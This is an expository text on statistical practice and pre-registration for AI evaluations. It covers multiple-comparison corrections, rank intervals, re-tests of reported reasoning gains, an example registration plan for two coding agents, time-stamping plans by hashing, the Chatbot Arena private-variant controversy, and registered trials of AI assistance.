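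The five-run comparison of A and B has a p-value of 0.017, which is below 0.05. But if the evaluator had tested the agents on four benchmarks and this was the lowest p-value, Holm's threshold for it would be 0.0125 and the lead would not be significant.

Luettgau and colleagues say that their approach needs no correction because it estimates everything in one model. Partial pooling does reduce false positives by pulling extreme results towards the average. But how well this works depends on how well the assumed distribution fits, and it doesn't guarantee any particular limit on the number of false positives.

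Counting wins across benchmarks does not replace testing whether each difference is significant. In Miller's invented example, one model leads another by 3.1 points on the coding benchmark HumanEval and 2.7 on MGSM but trails by 2.5 on the mathematics benchmark MATH. Neither lead is significant, because HumanEval has only 164 items and MGSM's 2,500 items come in just 250 groups. The MATH difference is significant, and it favours the model that won only one of the three benchmarks.

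Ranks are uncertain for the same reasons. In the LeetCode study by Zhou and colleagues, 12 of the 15 pairs of models with neighbouring ranks were statistically indistinguishable. For all but one model, the 95% interval for its rank covered two to four positions.

*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) builds such intervals for a model's rank from paired tests with Holm's correction. The best possible rank is one more than the number of significantly better models. The worst is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse. For example, if a model is compared with nine others, of which one is significantly better and five are significantly worse, its interval is 2 to 5. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) points out that the interval for one chosen model needs only the comparisons that involve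 it. With 16 models, that means 15 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to cover every model's rank at once.

### A detectable gap and a gap that matters

Significance depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the gap. If A and B each attempted 10,000 tasks five times, the standard error would be 0.33 points and a lead of 0.7 points would be significant, even though few buyers would change agents for a lead that small.

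The evaluator should therefore decide in advance what gap would matter. Suppose A costs more, and a buyer needs it to solve at least three more tasks per hundred. With an interval of 0.7 to 7.3, A is probably better, but the gap may be smaller than three. Evaluators can conclude that two agents are practically equal only if the whole interval for the difference lies inside the margin, for instance between −3 and 3, and a non-significant result doesn't guarantee that.

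The distinction matters in *MARO*, where Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026) compare their system of five cooperating agents, which answers questions about Korean policy reports, with a basic retrieval system. They used 100 questions and generated each answer three times. On a scale from 0 to 2, their system's answers were more complete by 0.226 (interval 0.115 to 0.344). Its advantage in correctness was 0.060 (interval −0.080 to 0.200), and became negative when they changed the grading procedure or the underlying model. The gain in completeness is detectable, but it doesn't justify the full design, because two simplified versions achieved a similar gain and the full system used at least 3.4 times as many model calls.

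A biased grader can also produce a significant gap, because a significance test counts the grader's errors as real results. Arawjo found that tests on an AI judge's raw scores gave too many false positives even when the judge agreed closely with people. For ratings on a five-point scale, the risk was greatest at agreement levels of 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". Prediction-powered inference corrects for this bias using human grades for a random sample of the answers. In its basic form, it takes the judge's average over all the answers and adds the sample average of the human grade minus the judge's grade. The resulting confidence interval includes the uncertainty in that correction.

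### Re-testing claimed gains in mathematical reasoning

Much of the research on training models to reason has relied on very small benchmarks. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) re-tested many of the gains claimed for small open models. It used the same software and type of hardware throughout, with ten runs on each of the three smallest benchmarks and three runs on each of three larger ones.

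One group of models started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B. Their developers had trained them further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Average scores on AIME'24 and the following year's contest were:

| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill (starting point) | 28.7 | 22.3 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 | 22.7 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 | 24.7 |
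| II-Thought | 32.0 | 24.0 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several benchmarks, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. They judged that II-Thought and FastCuRL had made modest gains that mostly didn't carry over to AIME'25. Only DeepScaleR improved robustly across benchmarks.

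Other methods did better. Reinforcement learning clearly improved models that had not already been trained with it. Oat-Zero, for example, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to 79.4% on the 500 problems of MATH500, though the standard instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions produced large gains that persisted on the newer contest, AIME'25. OpenThinker scored 30.5% on AIME'24 and 26.0% on AIME'25, while the model it started from scored 12.3% and 7.3%.

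In their re-test, Hochlehnert and colleagues make a version of the overlap mistake. They argue that the reinforcement-learning gains on AIME'24 fall within the range of R1-Distill's individual runs, but the gains are based on averages of ten runs, which vary much less than single runs. They count STILL-3 as showing no significant improvement, yet it beats R1-Distill by 6.0 points on AIME'24. The two models' published standard deviations imply a standard error of 2.3 points for that lead, so it is probably real on those 30 problems.

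Ten runs can't show whether the lead extends to other problems. If these models' success rates differed from problem to problem as much as A's and B's do, the standard error on 30 problems would stay above 5 points however many runs the researchers made, and they could reliably detect only a true gap of about 14 points or more. The AIME'25 results are therefore the more informative check, and STILL-3's lead there shrinks to 1.7 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute such drops to overfitting, meaning the methods had become tuned to the older contest. With 30 problems in each year, chance could also explain much of the drop.

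Later work identified contamination as another cause. Some studies had found that even random or incorrect rewards improved models' mathematics scores. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that these gains appeared mostly in Qwen2.5 models on benchmarks such as MATH-500 and AIME, and seldom in other families such as Llama. Its analysis indicates that Qwen2.5's original training data contained benchmark problems. More runs would not have exposed this, because contamination affects every run. The paper recommends using uncontaminated benchmarks and testing several model families.

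*Outcome-Routed Distillation and Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) repeated its main training run with a different seed to check whether its gains would recur. A gain of about 18 points in using software tools appeared again, with an interval from 15.7 to 20.8. The mathematics result did not, and the two seeds differed by more than 2 points in two of the three test settings. Two seeds are too few to measure run-to-run variation, but they were enough to show that the mathematics result depended on the seed.

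## Writing a pre-registration for an AI evaluation

The five-run comparison gave A's lead over B a p-value of 0.017. That p-value is valid only if the evaluator would have done the same analysis whatever the scores were. Suppose they would have added a sixth run or tried another scoring rule if B had come out ahead. Then A had several chances to win, and the real risk of a false positive was above 5%. Readers can't tell this from the finished report alone, but they can compare the report with a plan that the evaluator registered before seeing any results.

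### From clinical trials to AI

Medicine adopted pre-registration long before AI research did. ClinicalTrials.gov, the American public register of trials, opened in 2000 and now lists more than half a million studies. Psychologists took up the practice after many well-known findings failed to replicate. In a large 2015 replication project, 97% of the original studies had reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did, and their effects were about half as large. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) traces this history and argues that AI researchers should adopt the practice before they have a similar replication crisis.

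Pre-registration was still rare in natural language processing (NLP) in 2021. In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) searched the field's main archive and found only four papers that mentioned it, two of which shared a plan of their own. They drafted questions for researchers to answer when pre-registering several kinds of study. Researchers trying to reproduce a result, for example, state in advance what would count as success and how large a margin of error they will allow.

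A psychologist's data usually don't exist until the experiment takes place, but benchmark items may have been public for years. Van Miltenburg and colleagues consider it fine to register a plan when the items are already public, as long as nobody has yet produced the systems' outputs and scores. Researchers should disclose how well they already know the items.

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) adapts the practice to machine learning. Its template has two parts because researchers can't foresee every decision that training will require. Before training, they record the question, the outcome to predict, the inputs, the training and test data, any filtering, the metrics and the baselines. Before testing, they record the finished model, whether they have ever accessed the test data, any secondary analyses, and any changes to their earlier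 answers.

The choice of metric can greatly affect how well a model appears to perform. In one study that Hofman and colleagues describe, researchers could predict with nearly 100% accuracy whether a social media post would get at least ten re-posts. With the same data and type of model, they could explain only about 35% of the variation in the number of re-posts.

Six PhD students tried the template in 90-minute sessions. Their task was to predict depression in teenagers from a survey that offered 12 possible outcome measures. Several had to be reminded to commit to one approach instead of listing options. Hofman and colleagues think some would otherwise have tried two ways of framing the problem and kept the one that did better in training.

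They then asked the students what they would do if the test result was disappointing. Three said they would stick to the plan. The other three, who had filled in both parts of the template less than an hour earlier, described going back to the test data to improve the model, which would have made the final score unreliable unless they reported it. A study of six people with no comparison group can't measure how much the template helps, but it suggests that people can fill in a form without understanding why the test data must stay untouched.

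Anyone can pre-register a plan without approval, but a registered report has to be reviewed. Researchers submit the plan to a journal, and reviewers assess it before the results exist. If they accept it, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results, including null ones, provided the researchers follow the plan. Reviewers can therefore correct a faulty design before the researchers run the experiment, but someone has to find qualified reviewers. The terms are easy to confuse because two "pre-registration workshops" at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, in 2020 and 2021, actually used registered reports.

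### PREP-Eval, phase by phase

Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, offer a full procedure for AI evaluations, with a checklist for each step. It has six phases.

1. **Goals and objectives.** The team states why it is doing the evaluation and, separately, what it will measure. For A and B, the goal might be to choose which agent to buy, and the technical objective might be to estimate the difference between their scores to within a few points. The team also lists its resources, constraints and risks, and any expectations that could bias the design.
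2. **Evaluation design.** The team surveys existing methods, chooses one and justifies the choice by more than its popularity. It then specifies the analysis.
3. **Project plan.** The team drafts a plan and circulates it for comment. At step 3.2 it submits everything so far to a time-stamped repository, leaving out sensitive or irrelevant details such as team members' names.
4. **Data collection.** The team sets up the experiment, runs pilots if it needs them, collects the full data and cleans it.
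5. **Data analysis.** The team explores the data, carries out the planned analysis and checks its assumptions.
6. **Conclusions and review.** The team draws its conclusions and reviews how the evaluation went. At step 6.4 it registers the final report alongside the original plan and explains every deviation.

Carro and colleagues call the two registrations a desirable minimum. A team can also keep the whole plan under version control to record each change. The registration can be public, or visible only to a review board or a trusted third party. Public registration invites comments, which makes it harder for evaluators to register a study they have secretly finished, because they can't easily accept a reviewer's request to change it.

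This protocol accepts deviations if the team explains them, but those made in Phase 5 deserve more suspicion. In that phase, the team can revise its analysis and set rules for excluding data after exploring the results, so it may already know which rule favours which agent. Anything it decides then belongs under exploratory analysis, even if it has a good explanation.

To test the protocol, Carro and colleagues applied it to several existing studies, including a 2023 attempt to find prompts that make GPT-3 produce false statements. In their reconstruction, the goal was to raise the rate of false statements from about 30% to more than 70%. The study reached 74%, but it had no registered plan and gave no measure of uncertainty. With 100 prompts, the 95% interval around 74% runs from about 65% to 82%. The increase from 30% is clear, but the result doesn't establish that the true rate is above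 70%. If the researchers had specified the required precision in a plan, they would have seen this problem while they could still add prompts.

Carro and colleagues don't recommend the protocol for very urgent evaluations, purely exploratory work or routine tests with settled methods. It is most useful when other people will rely on the result as evidence, for example in an audit.

### The details that AI evaluations need

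Vaccaro lists 31 choices that researchers can adjust until an AI experiment gives the result they want, and her template is designed to make them commit to those choices in advance. She wrote it for behavioural experiments, in which language models play economic games or answer questions as human participants would. She considers ordinary benchmarks less vulnerable to such adjustment because their items and metrics are fixed. But evaluators of coding agents also choose scaffolds, budgets and retry rules, so most of the template applies to their work too.

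In a pre-registration, researchers give the exact version of each model, such as "gpt-4-0125-preview" instead of "GPT-4". For a model on a company's servers, they add the date of access, because the company may change the model without changing its name. For a downloaded model, they identify the exact file and any compression of its weights. They include every prompt in full, with system messages and examples, and specify the sampling parameters, maximum number of tokens, time limit and number of retries.

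The plan also needs a rule for malformed or missing answers. If a model refuses a task, researchers could retry it, exclude it or count it as a failure, and each option gives a different score. When language models grade the answers, researchers register each grader's version and prompt, and what they will do if graders disagree or refuse to grade.

Researchers also report how many prompts and which models they tried before registering, and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Trying 15 prompts is often a sensible part of designing a study, but readers need to know about it because the researcher may have picked the prompt that gave the expected result.

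When a plan has to adapt to pilot results, Vaccaro allows it if the researcher writes the rule beforehand. For example, the researcher could commit to adding 500 tokens of context if pilot accuracy is below 20%, and to switching to harder items from a reserve set if it is above 90%. For robustness checks, the researcher lists every prompt or model they intend to try and reports all the results.

Finally, researchers label each analysis as confirmatory or exploratory. For a confirmatory analysis, they name the outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting the result. They also state where they will share the outputs and code, and confirm that data collection hasn't started. They could still lie about this, but signing the statement makes a lie more damaging to their reputation if someone finds out.

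### Leaving room to tune the prompts

Registering every prompt word for word is hard when nobody has used the model yet. A prompt that suits one model may work badly on another, so a low score may reflect the prompt more than the model's ability. Evaluators call the search for prompts, tools and settings that bring out a model's ability "capability elicitation".

The UK AI Security Institute, a government evaluator, explains in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it often tests models under time pressure shortly before their release. It therefore designs, reviews and approves its experiments before it starts setting up the model for testing, and even drafts the report of the results. It describes this as amounting to pre-registration. The plan covers the background, tasks, baselines, scoring, analysis and the kind of headline claims to expect. It also includes a protocol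 for elicitation, but not the final prompts and settings, which staff can only find by working with the model.

The institute gives mostly practical reasons for planning ahead. Doing so reduces the work left for the testing period and gives research directors and external advisers time to comment. The institute doesn't mention depositing its plans in a public or time-stamped register, so this form of pre-registration improves the evaluation but gives outsiders no way to check it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science defines pre-registration in almost the same words and calls it best practice.

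An evaluator can combine Vaccaro's strictness with the institute's flexibility by registering in two stages, as Hofman and colleagues do. Before tuning, the evaluator registers the claim, the test items, the analysis and the tuning procedure, including how many prompts they will try and how they will choose the final ones. After tuning, but before any system attempts a test item, they register the final prompts word for word.

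The evaluator should tune prompts on development items that are separate from the test items. If the evaluator instead ran 20 equally good prompts for A once each on the 400 test tasks and reported the best run, A's score would be about 2.6 points too high through luck alone, given its within-item variance of 0.08. That is more than half of A's lead.

The International Network suggests setting aside two to five items for free experimentation, then using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final evaluation. It calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says the number of items matters more. The split would be a poor choice for A and B. With only 100 of the 400 tasks left for the evaluation, the true gap would have to be at least about 9 points for five runs to detect it reliably, compared with 4.7 points for the full set. Finding 60 extra tasks for development would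 be better.

Whether both agents should get the same prompt depends on the claim. The International Network recommends always scoring outputs the same way, but allows different prompts if the aim is to find out what each model can do. In that case, the agents should get equal tuning budgets. Hofman and colleagues note that researchers often put more effort into tuning their own method than into tuning the baselines, which makes their method's improvement look larger than it is.

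### A plan for agents A and B

The evaluator could have registered the following plan after tuning the instructions and before either agent attempted any of the 400 tasks.

1. **Claim.** Agent A solves a larger share than agent B of tasks like these from the same twelve projects. The claim is about the complete agents, including their scaffolds.
2. **Agents.** The attached files give each agent's exact model version, scaffold code, prompts and sampling settings. Both agents have 50 minutes per attempt, the same memory limit and no web access.
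3. **Items.** We will use the 400 tasks in the attached list. We have removed the published fixes from the project histories and checked today that every reference patch passes its tests.
4. **Earlier work.** We tried 20 versions of the task instructions for each agent on 60 other tasks from the same projects, and kept the version that scored highest. The best scores were 63% for A and 60% for B.
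5. **Runs.** Each agent will make five runs, or 2,000 attempts. We will alternate between the agents so that both face similar server conditions. We estimate an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 4.7 points.
6. **Scoring.** An attempt succeeds if the patch that exists at the deadline passes all the hidden tests. We will not overrule the tests.
7. **Main analysis (confirmatory).** For each task, we will subtract B's share of successful attempts from A's. We will report the mean of these differences with its 95% interval, and use a two-sided paired t-test at the 5% level.
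8. **Crashes and refusals.** If the logs show that a model provider's server or one of our machines failed, we will repeat the attempt up to twice. If it still fails for that reason, we will leave it out. If either agent has no valid attempt at a task, we will leave out the task for both. Refusals, timeouts, empty patches and attempts that exceed the memory limit count as failures. We will report how many of each there were for each agent.
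9. **Stopping rule.** We will stop after five runs per agent, and nobody will calculate either agent's score before then. If a provider withdraws a model early, we will use the runs that both agents have completed.
10. **Decision rule.** If the whole interval is above zero, we will conclude that A is better, and if it is all below zero, that B is. Otherwise we will report that the study does not settle the question. We will call A's lead large enough to matter to a buyer only if the whole interval is above 3 points.
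11. **Ablations (confirmatory).** Whatever the main result, we will make five runs of A without its retry loop and five runs of B's model in A's scaffold. We will compare each with the full agent A, using the same paired test and Holm's correction for two comparisons. We will credit the retry loop only if removing it significantly lowers A's score, and A's model only if A significantly beats B's model in the same scaffold.
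12. **Exploratory analyses.** We will compare results by project and by size of fix, and calculate an interval that treats projects as the unit of sampling. We will label these results as exploratory.
13. **Release and statement.** We will release all patches, logs and analysis code. Neither agent has attempted any of the 400 tasks in our tests.

Writing the decision rule reveals that the study could never show the agents to be practically equal, because the interval will be about 6.6 points wide and can't fit between −3 and 3. That width also means A would need to lead by about 6.3 points before the evaluator could call the lead large enough to matter. A buyer who needs either answer should pay for more tasks before the study begins.

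The final statement would be false if the evaluator had already made the single run in which A led by 16 tasks. They would have to disclose that run under "Earlier work" and exclude it from the analysis. Five new runs would remove the effect of chance in that run but not any effect of chance in the choice of tasks, so a fresh test of the claim would need new tasks.

### Where to register, and how to prove the date

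Researchers usually register their plans on the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted, two websites that store plans and record the date of submission. According to van Miltenburg and colleagues, a plan can stay private for up to four years on the Open Science Framework and indefinitely on AsPredicted. Hofman and colleagues suggest committing the plan to a code repository, which suits teams that already use one. However, Git, the standard version control software, lets authors set any date on a commit, so proof of the date has to come from a third party that keeps its own record of when the file arrived.

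Some evaluators can't upload their plan to any website, perhaps because it describes dangerous capabilities or an unreleased model. They can prove its date with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file (64 characters with the widely used SHA-256 method). The same file always gives the same string, and changing even one comma gives a completely different one. There is no known practical way to recover the file from the string or to construct another file that matches it.

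The evaluator adds a long random string to the plan, calculates the hash and sends only the hash to a time-stamping authority, which returns a signed and dated receipt. Later, the evaluator shows the plan to an auditor or publishes it, and anyone with the file can recalculate the hash and compare it with the receipt. Without the random string, an outsider who knew everything in the plan except, say, the pass mark could work it out by hashing a version for each possible mark until one matched. The evaluator must keep the exact file, because even an extra space will change the hash.

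PRML, an open-source tool, automates these steps. According to its developer's description on the funding site Manifund, it puts nine fields of an evaluation plan into a file, hashes the file and gets a timestamp from an independent authority. The developer also reviewed 29 case studies published by participants in Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a testing programme that asks them to publish their pass thresholds, and found that a reader could work out the decision rule in only three. The developer is raising money to solve this problem, but has published the assessment of each case for others to check. As of August 2026, hardly anyone used the tool. One assurance firm told the developer that its managed assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing, so the demand for separate proof may be small.

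The receipt proves that the file existed by a certain date. It doesn't prove that the evaluation was well designed, that the evaluator hadn't already run the test, or that they later followed the plan. PRML's developer says the main remaining technical gap is linking the plan to evidence from the run. An evaluator could also hash 20 plans and reveal only the one that matched the results. A public register makes this easier to spot, though van Miltenburg and colleagues acknowledge that it can't stop a determined fraudster from registering several plans.

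The date on a plan is much stronger evidence if the evaluator could not have had the results by then. The AI Security Institute finishes its plans before it starts setting up the model. If it also had the plans time-stamped, and the developer confirmed when it granted access to the model, outsiders could be sure that the institute had not written the plans to fit the results.

### Changing the plan

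Suppose both agents have finished their five runs, but nobody has calculated the scores. The evaluator notices the same unfamiliar error in the logs for six tasks. Their tests rely on a security certificate that expired after registration but before the first run, and even the reference patches now fail. The registered plan has no rule for this. The evaluator removes the six tasks for both agents and adds a note to the final report:

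> **Deviation from the registered plan.** We registered 400 tasks but used 394 in the main analysis. The tests for the other six used a certificate that expired before the first run, so no patch could pass them. We found the fault and removed the tasks before calculating either agent's score. Agent A leads by 4.1 points on the 394 tasks (95% interval 0.7 to 7.4) and by 4.0 points on all 400 (0.7 to 7.3).

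This deviation is acceptable because the fault affected both agents and the evaluator didn't know which one the change would help. Giving both results also shows readers that the change hardly matters. If the conclusion had depended on the six tasks, the evaluator would have needed to report that as prominently as the lead.

For example, PRML's developer set a public test on the project's Manifund page: the tool would go into maintenance mode unless other software adopted it by 1 December 2026. The developer later moved the deadline to 1 February 2027 and added other ways to pass, such as a paid contract. A dated correction on the page lists both changes and attributes the new date to the timing of funding decisions. Both changes make the test easier to pass, and readers can take that into account because the developer disclosed them.

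If the evaluator changes the claim itself, for example after finding that A leads only on small fixes, they can report the new claim as an exploratory result. To confirm it, they would need to register a new plan and run both agents on new tasks.

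## What pre-registration prevents and what it cannot

Pre-registration limits researcher degrees of freedom, the reasonable choices that evaluators could otherwise adjust until the system they favor came out ahead. Its value depends on how much those choices can change a result and how easily researchers can evade a plan.

### How much luck a choice can add

Vaccaro groups researcher degrees of freedom by stage, from choosing the model and writing the prompt to processing the answers and reporting the results. These choices multiply, so five prompts, three deadlines, two retry rules, two ways of treating crashed attempts and three scoring rules would give 180 versions of the comparison between A and B.

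Even without running all 180, an evaluator gets a biased result if they would have done a different analysis had B come out ahead. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this problem the garden of forking paths.

When someone does try several versions, it is easy to calculate how much luck adds to the best score. Suppose the evaluator runs $k$ equally good versions of A once each, and each score has a standard error $s$ around the true value $\mu$. The expected best score is

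$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best}] = \mu + c_k \, s$$

where $c_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten draws, $c_k$ is 1.54. A single run of A on the fixed 400 tasks has a standard error of 1.4 points, so reporting the best of ten runs adds about 2.2 points.

| Versions tried | Points that luck adds to the best score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.6 |
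| 10 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 3.5 |

The first few tries add most of the bias. Averaging five runs of each version would cut the bias from ten tries to about 1.0 point, and reporting a fresh run of the chosen version would remove it. If the versions really differ in quality, the best scorer is probably better than average, and choosing it is ordinary tuning. The fresh run's score would reflect that improvement without the bias from picking the highest score.

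A researcher's choices can also change the direction of a finding. Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, people's tendency to shift their estimates towards a number they have just seen. She combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 specifications. On her index, zero means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6. The results ranged from below zero to above 1.0, so a researcher could have picked specifications that showed human-like anchoring, none, or the reverse.

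The simulation shows how much researchers can change a result by selecting among specifications, but it overstates how much of that variation comes from arbitrary choices. If one model anchors and another doesn't, that is a real difference between the models. The choice of model becomes a degree of freedom only when researchers test a few models and make a claim about language models in general. Vaccaro also plots the specifications without error bars, so some of the spread may be due to chance.

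### Private testing on a public leaderboard

Selection of this kind has also affected Chatbot Arena, the voting site now called LMArena. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model there and published only the score of the one they released. For January to March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta (before its Llama 4 release), ten from Google and none from academic labs.

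*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a test of how much scores vary by chance, in which the same model was submitted twice under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. This is correct, since the gap is only about 1.1 standard errors. But a company that can choose the best of many scores benefits from this noise.

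The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of the gain. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent figures from its simulation: about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena calculates about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical critique of the simulation, attributes the larger gains to how much variation the researchers assumed between variants.

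If the variants are equally good, a rough calculation supports LMArena. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 variants would beat the average by about 14 points by chance. Larger gains require real differences between variants, which means the company has found a model that voters prefer. LMArena considers that a good use of the site. Whether voters prefer the model because it is more capable is a question of construct validity.

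LMArena also denies favouring anyone. It says its policy on testing unreleased models has been public since March 2024 and that any developer may submit as many variants as the site has capacity for. The software developer Simon Willison complained that its first reply, on social media, avoided the main problem, which is that companies can try dozens of models and publish only the best.

Under the policy LMArena adopted in May 2025, if a developer tested more than ten variants in parallel, the released model's score is provisional until the model receives 2,000 fresh votes. This reduces the bias but may not remove it. If the score still includes 3,000 votes from before the release, 2,000 new votes would reduce an 11-point bias to about 7 points. Scoring the released model only on fresh votes would remove the bias.

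### Registering before the model exists

An evaluator who registers a plan to test an existing model on an existing benchmark could have already run the test. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes testing on a model that has not been released yet. Researchers develop their procedure on current models, then register it along with a rule for which future models qualify. They run the confirmatory analysis on the first qualifying model released. The rule must be precise enough for an outsider to apply. It might name model families, set a maximum price and state how many unusable answers disqualify a model.

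The protocol is meant for studies that use language models to label data. In such studies, researchers can p-hack, which means adjusting the analysis until it gives a significant result, simply by rewording a prompt. Thomas and colleagues tested the protocol on two tasks where they knew that no effect existed:

- **Peer reviews.** Models judged whether a person or an AI had written each of 100 reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. The true share of AI reviews was taken to be zero, and a share of 3% or more counted as a false effect.
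- **Food diaries.** Models judged which of two consecutive days had fewer calories, for 100 pairs of days. No diet or other intervention separated the days, and the second day was really lower in 49 pairs. Choosing the second day at least 53% of the time counted as a false effect.

They used 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, with 11 configurations. Some configurations added worked examples or wording that hinted at the desired answer, and others changed the temperature or presented ten items at once. When a configuration produced a false effect on one model, they checked whether it did so again on the next model released. In the review task, 17 of 23 false effects did not recur, and in the diary task 32 of 44 did not, or about 73% in each.

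Thomas and colleagues conclude that their protocol would have stopped most of the p-hacking. But 100 flips of a fair coin give 53 or more heads about 31% of the time, so many of the false effects in the diary task could be luck, and luck seldom repeats. A fairer test is to compare the carry-over rate with how often any combination of model and configuration crosses the threshold. Their published scores give these figures:

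| Task | All combinations that cross the threshold | False effects that recur on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 of 197 (12%) | 6 of 23 (26%) |
| Food diaries | 44 of 184 (24%) | 12 of 44 (27%) |

In the diary task, finding a false effect on one model barely raised the chance of finding one on the next. Testing the same model on 100 new diary pairs would probably have exposed most of these false effects. Thomas and colleagues compared testing the next model with repeating the test on the same model, but only for real effects. Only two of the 184 combinations reached 59%, the significance threshold for a one-sided test on 100 items, so p-hackers using an ordinary test would have had very little to report.

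The review task gives better evidence that some configurations produce false effects in one model after another. Four of the six effects that carried over came from presenting reviews in batches of ten. One leading prompt, which described AI detection as promising, crossed the threshold on five OpenAI models in a row, from GPT 5 Chat to GPT 5.4. A researcher who registered that prompt for OpenAI models only would have kept the false effect four times out of five. Across all configurations, at least half of the false effects failed to carry over within each company's models, though the numbers are small. Thomas and colleagues recommend registering models from several companies.

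They also followed their own protocol, which they registered on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Seven configurations had produced false effects on GPT 5.4, the latest model before registration, and six of them produced none on Grok 4.20. With only seven cases, the 95% interval for that six-in-seven success rate runs from about 49% to 97%. Grok 4.20 crossed a threshold in 5 of its 22 combinations overall, so one recurrence in seven is about what chance would give.

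Thomas and colleagues disclose that GPT 5.4 came out too late to be on the registration's list of pilot models. Using its predecessor, GPT 5.3 Chat, would not have hurt their result, because none of that model's five false effects recurred on Grok 4.20.

Two further checks supported the protocol. When a simulated cheat registered the configuration with the highest false-positive rate, or the one that had worked most often so far, at least 60% of the false effects still failed to carry over. In the diary task, Thomas and colleagues created real effects by resampling the pairs. Tests on the next model detected these effects about as often as repeat tests on the same model did.

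Waiting for a new model without registering anything would not have prevented a false result. Four of the six models released after the registration still produced a false effect under at least one configuration, so a researcher free to search configurations could have found one. From August 2025 to May 2026, someone who registered on a random day would have had a short wait for the next eligible model, with a median of 10.3 days.

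The protocol therefore reliably prevents selection by luck, as any fresh registered test does, but unlike other such tests it also proves that the plan came first. It is less reliable against a prompt that misleads many models in the same way. It also doesn't suit a claim about agents A and B, because they already exist. Tasks written after registration would serve the same purpose for them.

### What happened when other fields registered their studies

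If researchers had been selecting favourable results, positive findings should become rarer once registration is required, and in medicine they did. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, after registration had become the norm, only two did. Registration may explain only part of the drop, because other things also changed over those decades. For example, patients' usual treatment improved, which makes a further benefit harder to show.

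In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared psychology papers from the same period. They found support for the first hypothesis in 96% of 152 ordinary articles and 44% of 71 registered reports. The gap can't be credited to the fixed plan alone, because journals had also promised to publish the registered reports whatever the results, and researchers may choose the format for hypotheses they already doubt.

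Pre-registration without that guarantee has a weaker record. *Preregistration in Practice* (van den Akker et al., 2024) compared 193 pre-registered psychology articles with 193 similar articles that were not pre-registered. The pre-registered articles had larger samples and more often included power calculations, but they did not have fewer positive results or smaller effects. Vaccaro cites this study as evidence that pre-registered research reports smaller effects and more null results, but the study found neither. Authors can still leave null results unpublished, and a vague plan leaves them many choices about how to analyze their data.

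Someone also has to compare the article with the plan. In 2023, Protzko and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that new findings from four psychology labs replicated about 86% of the time, and partly credited practices such as pre-registration. The journal retracted the article in 2024. The team had said that its analyses were pre-registered, but those behind the main claim were not. The editors also objected that the team had chosen outcomes and analyses with knowledge of the data. The retraction shows that a false claim of registration can get past reviewers, and that critics can expose it when the records are open. It doesn't show that registration fails to improve research.

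### Registered trials of AI with human participants

Some studies of how AI affects people now follow medical practice closely. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that could be misused (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They randomly assigned 153 people to have internet access with or without language models, then observed them in a real laboratory for eight weeks. They registered the trial on AsPredicted before participants started. They registered the detailed analysis during the trial, before the analysts knew who was in which group.

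The registered main outcome was completing three core tasks. In the group with language models, 5.2% of participants did so, compared with 6.6% in the other group, so there was no sign of a benefit. Among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, 79.7% of those with language models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of the others (p = 0.025). Without a registered main outcome, Hong and colleagues could have made this their headline result. Because the plan had named one, they reported it as a secondary result.

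They also label as post hoc an analysis that combines all five tasks. It estimates that language models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They lowered the threshold for success on one task after the study had ended, but before they knew who was in which group. They explain that the original threshold didn't fit the materials they could provide. The change could still affect the result, but they couldn't know which group it would favour.

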